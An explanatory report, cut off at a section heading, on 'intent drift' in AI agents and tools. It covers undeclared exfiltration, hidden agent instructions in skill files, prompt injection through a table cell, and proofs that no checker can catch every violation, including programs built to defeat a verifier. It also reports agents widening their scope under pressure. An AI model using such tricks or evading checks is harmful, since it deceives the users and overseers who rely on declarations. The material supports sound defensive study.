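# Intent drift: when an agent's code does something other than its declared task

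## What intent drift means

Intent drift is a mismatch between an AI agent's declared task and what the agent does when it runs. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model breaks a task into steps, calls other software to carry them out and acts with little human supervision. Intent drift can also occur in the components that agents use. For example, a tool described as a "currency converter" shows intent drift if its code also copies the user's files to an outside server.

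*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system built around agents, defines intent drift as a mismatch between an agent's manifest and its "actual behavioral objective". The manifest is a structured declaration of the agent's task and of the data, network access and tools it needs, which the agent must submit before it starts. In the paper's example, an agent claims to perform "data analysis" while its code scans the network for other machines, probes for passwords and keys, or secretly sends data out (exfiltration). The paper adds that static analysis, which judges a program from its text without running it, cannot rule out every such case because the question is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program.

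"Objective" is an awkward word in that definition because it refers to what an agent or its author wants, which nobody can observe directly. The example instead relies entirely on what the code does, and Zhao and colleagues concede that no one can precisely determine the true intent of arbitrary code. It is safer to compare the declaration with the code's behaviour, which leaves traces such as opened files and network connections.

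### Manifests, tools and skills

Declarations take several forms, which differ in how much they bind the code. The strictest is the AgenticOS manifest, under which an agent gets no access to anything the manifest leaves out. The manifest lists the agent's identity and version, the inputs it may read, the places it may write to, the network domains it may contact, the tools and models it may use, the rules for which data may flow where, and when a person must confirm an action.

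Most agents in use today rely on looser declarations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Each tool has a name, a schema listing the arguments it accepts, and a description in ordinary language. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language model chooses tools from this text alone. The model has no access to the code while it plans, and the protocol does not check that the text matches the code.

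The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and that developers should not trust a tool's description unless it comes from a server they trust. Servers can also attach labels to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that these labels are hints, and that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, wondered how a client could use a label it had no reason to trust. The maintainers decided to let each client choose how much weight to give the labels.

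An agent skill is an installable package that extends an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a directory containing a file, SKILL.md, with metadata and written instructions; scripts are optional. Skills complicate the idea of "code" because the agent acts on the instructions much as a computer executes a script. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, therefore count the instructions as part of a skill's behaviour, alongside its scripts, and treat only the descriptive metadata as its declaration. In one real skill they cite, the author describes it as a messaging integration but also uses the metadata file to order the agent to use the skill for every question a user asks and to route each exchange through a background script. Wu and colleagues would count that order as behaviour, even though it is in the file meant for descriptions, because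 they classify text by its content.

### A sales report in three versions

Suppose an agent declares that it will read one sales table and write one summary report. Its manifest lists the table as the only input, the report as the only output, and no network domains.

The *faithful* version reads the table, adds up the figures and writes the report.

The *uploading* version does all of that and also sends a copy of the table to an outside server. Its report is identical to the faithful version's, so a user who checks the result finds nothing wrong.

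In the *chartless* version, the author also declares that the tool will produce a chart of monthly sales, but the code contains nothing that draws one. Users will notice the missing chart quickly, but the false promise may already have gotten the tool chosen, since a language model looking for a tool that makes charts will prefer this one to a more honestly described rival.

*SkillConsist* (2026), a study of inconsistencies in agent skills, would classify the upload as implemented but undeclared and the chart as declared but unimplemented. It also has a category for outright conflict, which would apply to an agent that deleted the sales table instead of summarising it.

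### The inconsistency formula

Shi and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula. They write a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$. $D$ is everything the language model can see about the tool: its name, its argument schema and its description. $C$ is the code. The tool is inconsistent when

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

$\Phi$ (phi) stands for the tool's functionality. $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ is the functionality the description claims or implies, and $\Phi_{\text{act}}$ is what the code performs. $\Psi$ (psi) stands for effects on the environment, such as changed files, transmitted data or heavy disk use. $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$ is the set of effects the description discloses, and $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ is the set the code produces. The symbol $\nsubseteq$ means "is not contained in". The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so either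 condition alone makes a tool inconsistent.

The formula was written for MCP tools, but it carries over to an agent if the manifest takes the place of $D$.

| Version | Is the claimed function the actual one? | Are all actual effects declared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| Uploading | Yes | No, the upload is undeclared | Inconsistent |
| Chartless | No, the chart is missing | Yes | Inconsistent |

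Functions have to match exactly, while effects only have to stay within what the author declared. The faithful agent would still be consistent if its manifest allowed it to write a temporary file and it never wrote one.

Shi and colleagues divide functional mismatches into undeclared functionality, overclaimed functionality (the chartless agent), misclaimed functionality (the code does a different job altogether), and ambiguous functionality. They divide undeclared effects into excessive resource use, changes to persistent state, and data leakage (the uploading agent). Uploading the table could also count as an extra function rather than a side effect. The agent would then fall under undeclared functionality, but the result would be the same, because an extra function makes the first half of the formula true.

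Ambiguous descriptions fit the formula less well. One real tool in Shi and colleagues' study has the description "Process some data", and its code only inserts two values into a fixed sentence. That description is too vague to yield a single $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ to compare with the code. They still class such tools as inconsistent, because a model cannot tell from the description what the tool is for.

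Deciding how much a tool's author has to disclose is harder. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves each city the user looks up, updates a user profile and sends a record of the query to an analytics service. Under the formula these effects are undeclared and the tool is inconsistent, though many developers would call them routine. The definition of excessive resource use includes a threshold so that trivial use does not count, but the definition of a state change has none. Someone applying it strictly could flag any tool that writes an unmentioned log file. A person or a model must determine what an ordinary-language description covers before the formula can make the comparison precise.

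Wu and colleagues try to reduce that room for judgement with a fixed vocabulary of 29 capabilities, grouped into seven categories such as network access, file access and credentials. They write $D(s)$ for the capabilities a skill declares and $A(s)$ for those its code and instructions contain, and count a difference in either direction. Capabilities in $A(s)$ but not $D(s)$ are *under-specified*, and those in $D(s)$ but not $A(s)$ are *over-specified*.

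If the uploading agent were packaged as a skill, its network capability would be under-specified. The chartless agent would probably pass, since none of the seven categories covers drawing charts, and saving a chart needs the same file access as saving the report. An agent with declared but unused network access would fail this test for holding a privilege it does not need, but it would not violate the effects half of the formula from Shi and colleagues. Counts of "mismatches" based on the two definitions therefore measure different things.

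Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed vocabulary has a blind spot too. Their data-flow analysis records what kind of operation sends the data but not where the data goes. If the sales agent had declared network access to fetch exchange rates and then used it to send the table to a stranger, the two connections would look alike.

### Declaration, behaviour and motive

The word "intent" conflates the declared task, the code's behaviour, and what somebody wanted. The formula compares only the first two, so it does not identify motive, and the same mismatch can have very different motives behind it.

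The uploading agent's author may have planned to steal sales data and written an innocent description as cover. Or the author may have used an online service to lay out the report and not thought to mention that the service receives the whole table. Or the first release may have worked entirely offline, and a later one added cloud backup without anyone updating the description. The code could be identical in all three cases, and in each one a user with confidential figures in the table has lost control of them.

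Shi and colleagues allow for all of these causes and define inconsistency without reference to the author's intent. Two of their real cases show why. One tool's description offers to convert a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploads the file to an external service. Another tool offers weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates. The weather tool looks like a mistake, since users would soon notice they were getting currency data. The PDF tool is harder to judge, because the upload could be theft or just the easiest way to get text recognition.

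Wu and colleagues tried to sort mismatches by cause, labelling 163,754 deviations in skills from one public registry with rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Only 10% of deviations involving file access looked adversarial, against 96% of those involving hidden instructions to the agent. The higher figure is plausible, since there are few innocent reasons to hide instructions. The intent labels are a classifier's guesses, and the researchers' human checks did not cover them. The oversight share also includes about 8,000 deviations that the classifier found ambiguous. Wu and colleagues say that a label such as "documentation error" describes the package and not the developer's state of mind.

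Watching a program run does not establish its author's motive either. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, ran 4,287 suspicious skills and found that 762 triggered at least one warning sign. Two researchers independently reviewed the evidence and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools whose proper job looks alarming, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The declaration matters because it distinguishes a password manager, whose description leads users to expect it to read passwords, from the sales agent, which has no such reason to read them.

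The motive behind intent drift may come from someone other than the agent's author. For example, someone could type a sentence into a cell of the sales table telling the agent to send the file to a given address. This is prompt injection, where text that the agent should treat as data acts as a command to the language model. If the agent obeys, its behaviour no longer matches its manifest, even though its author did not intend this and its code may contain nothing about uploading. To cover this case, a definition of intent drift has to consider what the agent does when it runs, not only the program's text.

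### Other uses of the term

In this report, intent drift means a mismatch between an agent's declared task and what its code does, whatever the cause and whether the mismatch appears gradually or exists from the first run. Other writers use the term for different problems.

An older use comes from network engineering, where "intent" is a goal that an administrator sets for a whole network without specifying how to reach it. According to *Intent-Based Networking*, a 2022 informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, intent drift occurs when a system meets the intent at first and then gradually stops doing so. The word "drift" fits this meaning better than it fits the AgenticOS definition, because the uploading agent doesn't have to change over time. It can send the table away on the day the agent is released.

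In 2026, identity management specialist Dhivya Balasubramanian wrote about intent drift in security controls for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals. She uses the term for the widening gap between the reason an organisation built a control and the threats the organisation now faces. Her example is the 2022 breach at Uber, in which an attacker with a contractor's stolen login sent the contractor repeated approval requests until the contractor accepted one. The system's designers had assumed that users would approve only their own logins, but attackers had learned to wear users down. Because the system still did what its makers declared, this is not intent drift in the AgenticOS sense. The remedy also differs. Balasubramanian recommends asking whether the original reason for a control still holds before automating it, whereas drift in the AgenticOS sense calls for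 comparing a program with its description.

Microsoft's use of the term is closer to the AgenticOS one and easier to confuse with it. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) start from an *intent profile*, a structured account of what an agent is for and what it must not do. They build it from the organisation's policies, the agent's assigned role and the developer's configuration, and the organisation's policies take priority in any conflict. An agent *preserves* intent if every step it takes is consistent with the profile. Otherwise, intent drift occurs. Formally, a run drifts if $C(a_t, h_t, P) = 0$ for some step $t$, where $a_t$ is the agent's behaviour at that step, $h_t$ is the context, $P$ is the profile, and $C$ is 1 for consistent behaviour and 0 otherwise.

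A malicious request is not itself drift, and an agent that refuses it has preserved intent. An agent can drift even when all its tool calls are authorised, if it makes one for a purpose outside its role.

The AgenticOS sense compares an agent's behaviour with its own declaration, while Microsoft's definition compares it with what the company using the agent allows. For example, a vendor might openly declare that its sales agent uploads the table, and a company that forbids sending sales data outside might install it. When the agent uploads the table, it drifts under Microsoft's definition but not in the AgenticOS sense. An agent that keeps an undeclared log file, at a company with no objection to log files, drifts in the AgenticOS sense but not under Microsoft's definition.

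Two papers from September 2026 use the term for failures during a conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the continuing influence of instructions that the user has since replaced or withdrawn. For example, a manager asks for sales by region, then changes the request to sales by product, but still gets a report by region. This can happen even when the tool's description is completely accurate.

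*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) uses the term to mean that an agent widens its authorised scope under pressure. In a simulated Hong Kong asset manager, an agent was supposed to email quarterly updates only to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. A simulated manager then sent it six messages pressing for larger numbers. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the three conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't. (The paper's summary gives 2 runs instead of 4, a figure from a milder test with three messages.) In the runs without the conditions, the instructions said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. The behaviour hardly contradicted so vague a description, so these runs are closer to what Shi and colleagues call ambiguous functionality than to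 a violation of a declared task.

Voroshilov builds on research into *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a simulated stock trader. The trader was given one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of its portfolio, and then received news and emails that favoured profit. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the trader spends in line with the original goal, compared with a run without such pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

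The uploading agent shows no goal drift, since it behaves the same way on every run. A trading agent that starts with clean stocks and gradually moves to polluting ones does show goal drift. If its operators declared the emissions goal in a manifest, its later trades are also intent drift.

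## Why no program checker can settle every case

Zhao and colleagues claim that static analysis cannot rule out every case of intent drift. Their claim rests on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A short argument extends this result to whether a program will upload a file, or take almost any other action a manifest might forbid.

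### The halting problem

A program that adds up twelve monthly figures finishes, or *halts*. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number until the number turns negative runs forever, at least on an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It is easy to tell from the code whether each of these programs halts. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can tell this correctly, in finite time, for every program and every input.

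Running a program is not enough to decide whether it halts. If it halts, we have the answer, but if it is still running after a year, it could halt in the next second or never.

To prove that no such procedure exists, suppose that someone has written one, called `halts(p, x)`. It takes the text of a program `p` and an input `x`, and answers yes if `p` halts on `x` and no if it doesn't. The input can be any text, including the text of a program, just as a word processor can open a file of computer code. Now use `halts` to write another program:

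```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) answers yes:
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

`contrary` takes a program's text, calls `halts` to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite.

When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` gives the wrong answer. If `halts` returns yes, meaning that `contrary` will halt, then `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns no, `contrary` stops immediately. This contradicts the assumption that `halts` is always right. The rest of `contrary` is trivial to write, so `halts` must be the impossible part.

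Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because one can draw it as a table. Each row is a program, and each column is a program's text used as input. The entries here are made up.

| | Text of $P_1$ | Text of $P_2$ | Text of $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| $P_2$ | halts | **halts** | runs forever |
| $P_3$ | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |
| `contrary` | runs forever | runs forever | halts |

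The bottom row reverses the bold entries on the diagonal, so it differs from every row above it in at least one place. If the table listed every program, `contrary` would have a row in it, and that row would have to differ from every row, including itself.

The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so a faster computer or a cleverer method would not help. A language model would not help either, because it is also a program that `contrary` could call.

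Although the halting problem is unsolvable, halting is *confirmable*, meaning that some procedure eventually accepts every program that halts and never accepts one that doesn't. The procedure runs the program and accepts if it halts. Running forever is not confirmable. If it were, we could alternate between steps of the two procedures. Every program either halts or runs forever, so one of the procedures would eventually accept, which would solve the halting problem.

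### From halting to the sales-table agent

The sales agent's manifest allows it to read one table and write one report, with no network access. Take any machine $M$ and any input $w$, and build this version of the agent:

```
sales_agent(table):
    write the summary report
    simulate M on input w
    upload(table)
```

The simulation takes place entirely in the agent's memory, so $M$ cannot open files or connections of its own. It only computes, and it either finishes or it doesn't. If $M$ halts on $w$, the agent reaches the last line and uploads the table, which violates the manifest. If $M$ never halts, the agent never gets past the simulation. It has written its report and sent nothing. In short:

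$$\text{the agent uploads the table} \iff M \text{ halts on } w$$

Suppose someone has a perfect checker for intent drift. To find out whether $M$ halts on $w$, they paste $M$ and $w$ into the template above and submit the agent with its usual manifest. A verdict of "drift" means that $M$ halts, and "no drift" means that it runs forever. The same steps work for every machine and input, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

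One could instead reject any program whose text contains an `upload` instruction that the manifest doesn't allow. That may be a sensible policy, but it doesn't determine whether the instruction ever runs. When $M$ never halts, the instruction never runs, so the agent complies with its manifest and the rejection is a false alarm.

The same limit applies to false promises. Suppose the manifest promises a chart of monthly sales, and the last line of the agent draws that chart instead of uploading the table. The agent then draws the chart exactly when $M$ halts, so no checker can identify every agent that fails to draw its promised chart either.

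### Rice's theorem and its scope

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to a whole family of questions about programs. To state his theorem, list all programs in a standard order and let $\varphi_i$ be the function that program number $i$ computes. The function is *partial*, which means that it may have no value for some inputs, namely those on which the program never halts. Now take a property $Q$ that such functions may have or lack, and collect the numbers of all the programs whose functions have it:

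$$S_Q = \{\, i : Q(\varphi_i) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

By Rice's theorem, membership in $S_Q$ is undecidable whenever $Q$ is both non-trivial and extensional. *Non-trivial* means that some but not all computable functions have the property. *Extensional* means that the property depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it.

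No checker can settle the extensional property "returns the correct total for every sales table" for all programs, but anyone can count lines to check whether a program's text is less than 100 lines long. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) state the theorem too broadly when they apply it to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the idealised computer used in such proofs. Having fewer than ten internal states is a non-trivial property, because some Turing machines have it and others don't, yet it is easy to check.

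Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties, which depend only on the function a program computes. The faithful and uploading versions of the sales agent compute the same function, because they turn the same table into the same report. Only the faithful version never uploads the table, so "never uploads the table" is not an extensional property, and the theorem as stated does not cover it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) does not address this limit and applies the theorem directly to the property "This agent only accesses approved APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program uses another).

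An earlier paper, *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), treats a program as a function that returns both its output and a trace of its effects on the outside world. Under this definition, the two sales agents compute different functions because their traces differ, so Rice's theorem applies.

Defining a program's function by its input-output pairs misses what a program does if it never finishes. An agent that uploads the table and then loops forever returns no output, so it produces no pair. Under this definition, it computes the same function as an agent that loops forever without doing anything. The direct reduction from the halting problem covers this case because it depends only on whether the agent reaches the upload instruction.

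### What a finite record can settle

Proving that a yes-or-no question is undecidable doesn't by itself show which answer can't always be confirmed. If a program halts, running it long enough will confirm that, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never halt. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which answers can be confirmed for rules about agents.

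In the paper, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper can read the code, run it for any length of time, and consult two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each rulebook entry must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program uploads a file can be the number of steps after which the upload happens, since anyone can run the program for that many steps and check.

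A class of programs is confirmable exactly when it has a rulebook of this kind. Given a rulebook, a procedure can confirm that a program is in the class by trying every possible certificate in turn until one passes. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the class, the number of steps it takes to accept a program can serve as that program's certificate.

Theorem 1 applies this to three rules.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
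|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same thing whichever value a secret has | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |

The sales agent above proves the first row. If the agent ever uploads the table, a record of the run up to that point proves the upload. A rulebook that certified every compliant agent would have to certify this one whenever $M$ runs forever. Certifying it would confirm that $M$ never halts, and no rulebook can do that for every machine that runs forever.

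For confidentiality, let the secret be a single bit, such as whether a particular client appears in the sales table. The agent publishes a series of values, and it complies if the series is the same for both values of the secret. Two small programs are enough for the proof:

```
first(secret):
    simulate M on input w
    publish secret

second(secret):
    if secret is 1:
        simulate M on input w
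    publish 0
```

If $M$ runs forever, `first` publishes nothing, whatever the secret is, so it complies. If $M$ halts, `first` publishes the secret. If every compliant program had a certificate, then whenever $M$ runs forever, the certificate for `first` would confirm that it does.

In `second` the outcomes are reversed. If $M$ halts, the program publishes 0 for both values of the secret and complies. If $M$ runs forever, the program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1, so the published series reveals the secret. If every *violation* had a certificate, the certificate would confirm that $M$ runs forever. Someone watching the silent run can't tell whether it has leaked the secret or is just slow.

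Many individual leaks are still easy to confirm. If a program publishes 0 in one run and 1 in the same position in the other, two short records prove the leak. The theorem rules out a method that catches every leak. It also assumes that the observer sees the published values and their order but cannot time the runs. An observer who could time them would be applying a different rule, which the theorem does not cover.

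A checker also cannot always confirm compliance with the response rule or violations of it. Suppose a program handles request number $n$ by simulating $M$ for $n$ steps, then loops forever if $M$ has halted and answers otherwise. It answers every request only if $M$ never halts, which no checker can confirm for every $M$. Another program simulates $M$ until it halts before answering anything. If $M$ never halts, this program answers no requests, so confirming the violation would also require confirming that $M$ never halts.

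Theorem 2 gives the general test. Call a finite record of what a program visibly does, on finitely many inputs, a *pattern*. A program *extends* a pattern if its behaviour on those inputs begins as the pattern does, whatever it does afterwards. Now take a class $C$ of programs defined by what an observer can see them do. Pérez-Acle proves that $C$ is confirmable if and only if a procedure can list a set $\mathcal{B}$ of patterns such that

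$$C = \{\, p : p \text{ extends some } \beta \in \mathcal{B} \,\}$$

A finite record of a program's behavior can confirm a claim only if nothing the program does later could make the claim false. For example, a record can confirm that a program has uploaded the table, but not that it never uploads the table, because the next step may be the upload. Nor can a record confirm a leak when one run has published a value and the other has not yet done so, because the second run may still publish it.

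A finite record can confirm that a program draws a chart for a particular table, because the record can include the chart, but it can't confirm that the program draws a chart for every table, because there are infinitely many. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else.

The theorem also yields a version of Rice's theorem for visible behaviour, including that of programs that never finish. Suppose a rule about visible behaviour permits a program that never does anything visible, and pick some program $q$ that the rule forbids. Build a program that silently simulates $M$ on $w$ and, if the simulation halts, behaves like $q$. The rule permits this program exactly when $M$ runs forever on $w$. If the rule forbids the silent program instead, the same construction works with a permitted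 $q$. So no checker can decide any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others.

### A program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture

The machine $M$ can stand for an ordinary mathematical question. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as $10 = 3 + 7$. Pérez-Acle uses the conjecture to build a program much like this one:

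```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
upload(table)
```

The program uploads the table if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The code is four lines long and is not obfuscated, but proving that it never uploads the table would also prove the conjecture.

Testing can't settle the question either. Mathematicians have found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below $4 \times 10^{18}$. Pérez-Acle ran a version of the program for up to a million steps, reaching the number 2,000,004, and saw nothing forbidden. A control program that relied on the false conjecture that every square is below one million misbehaved at step 1,001.

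AI has recently helped settle several famous problems in mathematics, but Goldbach's conjecture was still open in mid-November 2026. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (Gou, Wang and Xu, 2026) derives a formula for the number of ways to write a large even number as a sum of two primes, with each prime weighted by its logarithm. The derivation assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Ratios Conjecture, two then unproved statements about L-functions, which encode how the primes are distributed. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, released a proof of the first (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The derivation still has to assume the second. Even with both, the formula guarantees a solution only for sufficiently large even numbers, which leaves a finite range to check.

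*The Goldbach exceptional set* (Pintz and Althöfer, 2026) limits how many counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture there could be. The bound depends on a number $\theta$. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, $\theta$ is $1/2$, and the number of counterexamples up to $X$ grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{X}$. The bound still allows a counterexample, and one would be enough to trigger the upload.

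A mathematical proof can settle such a case. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, nobody could have certified a program that searched for a counterexample to it and uploaded the table on finding one. Now the proof can serve as the certificate. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would certify the four-line program in the same way.

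### A program that looks for its own certificate

A mathematical breakthrough would not help with the next example. Suppose that `verify(p, c)` checks whether `c` is a valid certificate that program `p` never uploads the table. Suppose also that `verify` is *sound*, so that it never accepts a certificate for a program that does upload it. Now write:

```
for c = 0, 1, 2, 3, ...:
    if verify(my own code, c) accepts:
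        upload(table)
```

Certificates are finite, so the program can number them and try each in turn. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own code in this way.

If `verify` accepted a certificate for this program, the program would upload the table, and `verify` would have certified a program that violates its manifest. A sound verifier never does that, so the search for a certificate never succeeds and the program never uploads anything. The program therefore complies with its manifest, but `verify` cannot certify it.

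That paragraph is a proof that the program is compliant, so the program can be added to an approved list, and the enlarged verifier is still sound. But applying the same recipe to the enlarged verifier produces another such program. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound rulebook for safe programs omits infinitely many safe programs, so no finite number of additions can complete it.

The omitted programs need not be enormous. For a verifier of $n$ bits, the recipe gives a program of $n$ bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple verifiers. One verifier accepted any program whose text did not contain the forbidden operation, and another accepted programs that halted within 1,000 steps without performing it. Each resulting program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its verifier. No verifier certified the program built around it, though none of the programs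 performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

### From Turing to viruses and superintelligence

The forbidden-action version of the problem dates from the start of the theory. Turing's 1936 paper, which predates the term "halting problem", proves that no general method can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Replacing "print the symbol" with "upload the table" gives the question about the sales agent. Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent limit the same year.

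In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen applied the argument to computer viruses, which he defined as programs that infect others by inserting copies of themselves. If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so no perfect detector can exist. This program is `contrary` with infection in place of halting. An antivirus industry still grew in the following years, because customers were willing to buy products that missed some viruses and raised some false alarms.

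Alfonseca and colleagues extended the argument to superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, in a paper that first appeared in 2016 and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. They define a function `Harm(R, D)` that determines whether program $R$ will harm humans when given input $D$. They then build a program that runs an arbitrary machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then carries out an explicitly harmful operation. This program harms humans exactly when $T$ halts, so `Harm` cannot exist. The sales agent example uses the same construction, but its final operation is milder.

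The proof about `Harm` is sound, but the paper's title overstates the result. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out, the result covers only arbitrary programs. To apply it to a particular superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate any Turing machine and that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but without network hardware, it will not upload a table to the internet whatever it runs.

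Their definition of containment also requires a control strategy to stop the machine when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off would therefore not count as containment, even though it would harm nobody.

### What a checker can still do

These results rule out a method that works for *every* program, but static analysis can still clear many individual ones. Suppose the faithful sales agent reads a finite table, loops once over its rows, and writes a report, all in a language with no way to open a connection. A checker can then establish from the code alone that the agent never uploads anything.

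Pérez-Acle's even simpler example is the class of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. A checker can recognise all of these programs by their form, and they all satisfy the safety, confidentiality and response rules. A checker can therefore correctly clear this infinite class without being able to judge every program outside it.

Undecidability is a property of the whole collection of programs, not of any single program. If one checker always answers "compliant" and another always answers "violating", one of them is right about the Goldbach program, though nobody knows which. Every checker fails on some program, but another checker may handle that program easily.

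No checker for unrestricted programs can always stop, always be right and always give a verdict. Every real tool lacks at least one of these properties. Some searches for a proof may run forever. Pattern matchers and language-model reviewers always return an answer, but some of their answers are wrong. A conservative checker rejects any program it cannot show to be compliant, so it also rejects some compliant ones. Restricting the programs, for example by limiting their running time or memory, makes a perfect checker possible in principle, though it may be too slow to use.

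Adding randomness does not let a checker settle every case, which matters because language models often generate text partly at random. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised checker had at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every program, it could be converted into an ordinary checker that was always right. A language model may still correctly judge most of the agents it checks, depending on which programs people submit and whether any were written to defeat it.

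## How far the impossibility result reaches

The proofs so far concern programs that may run forever and checkers that must never be wrong. Pérez-Acle suggests asking three questions before applying these proofs to a real system. Can the agent submit code in a language that expresses every computation, with no fixed limit on running time? Does the rule concern what the program visibly does, not just what its text contains? Must a machine be able to check the evidence for every verdict? If any answer is no, a checker may do better than the theorems suggest. Strictly speaking, the answer to the first question is no for every physical computer, because its memory is finite.

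### Finite memory and time limits

A computer with $m$ bits of state, counting both its data and its place in the program, can be in at most $2^m$ configurations. If a program takes no new input and has not uploaded the sales table after $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier configuration and can only repeat itself from there, so it will never upload it. The question is therefore decidable on such a machine, by running the program for $2^m$ steps and checking whether it uploads the table.

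The trouble is that $2^m$ grows very quickly with $m$. A machine with 100 bits of state, about enough to store the twelve characters of the name `sales_report`, has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ configurations. Visiting them all at a billion steps per second would take 40 trillion years. An ordinary laptop has more than a hundred billion bits of memory.

A time limit is more manageable, because the operator chooses it. Suppose the operator stops the sales agent after $T$ steps and only wants to know whether it uploads the table before then. Running a copy for $T$ steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an upload goes nowhere, gives the answer. A checker that reads the code might hope to get there sooner. By Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3, no checker can do so for every program and always be right. The proof uses a relative of `contrary`:

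```
defiant():
    ask the checker: does defiant upload the table within T steps?
    if the checker answers no:
        upload(table)
    otherwise:
        stop
```

As with `contrary`, either answer is wrong if the checker gives it early enough for `defiant` to act before the $T$-step limit. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running the checker inside another program. The program itself stays short because writing down $T$ takes only about $\log_2 T$ bits. Raising the limit from a thousand steps to a trillion adds about 30 bits to the code and makes the check a billion times longer.

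Pérez-Acle built such opponents for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven were wrong about their own opponents at every limit. These checkers included one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

Setting $T = 2^{100}$ connects this result to the 100-bit machine. A checker that is always right about the first $2^{100}$ steps of every program must spend on the order of $2^{100}$ steps on some program with a short text. But that program contains a copy of the checker, and the proof does not show that the program can run in 100 bits of state. The bound therefore does not rule out a faster checker that handles only programs that fit. For those programs, Pérez-Acle proves a limit on memory instead. A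 checker that is always right about $m$-bit programs needs more than $m$ bits of memory, minus an allowance that depends on the length of the checker's code.

Running $T$ steps may be practical. If the sales agent has a one-minute limit, the operator can rehearse the job for a minute before letting it run. But the rehearsal covers only one table. An agent that behaves well on June's figures might upload July's, so the operator would have to rehearse every table the agent could receive. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes this procedure for checking whether a program always stops within 100 steps. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols, so a checker can try every input of that length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are $2^{100}$ of them. A time limit makes the question decidable for all tables, but a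 practical checker needs some way to reason about many tables at once, and for complicated code it may not have one.

### Programs that nobody wrote to defeat a checker

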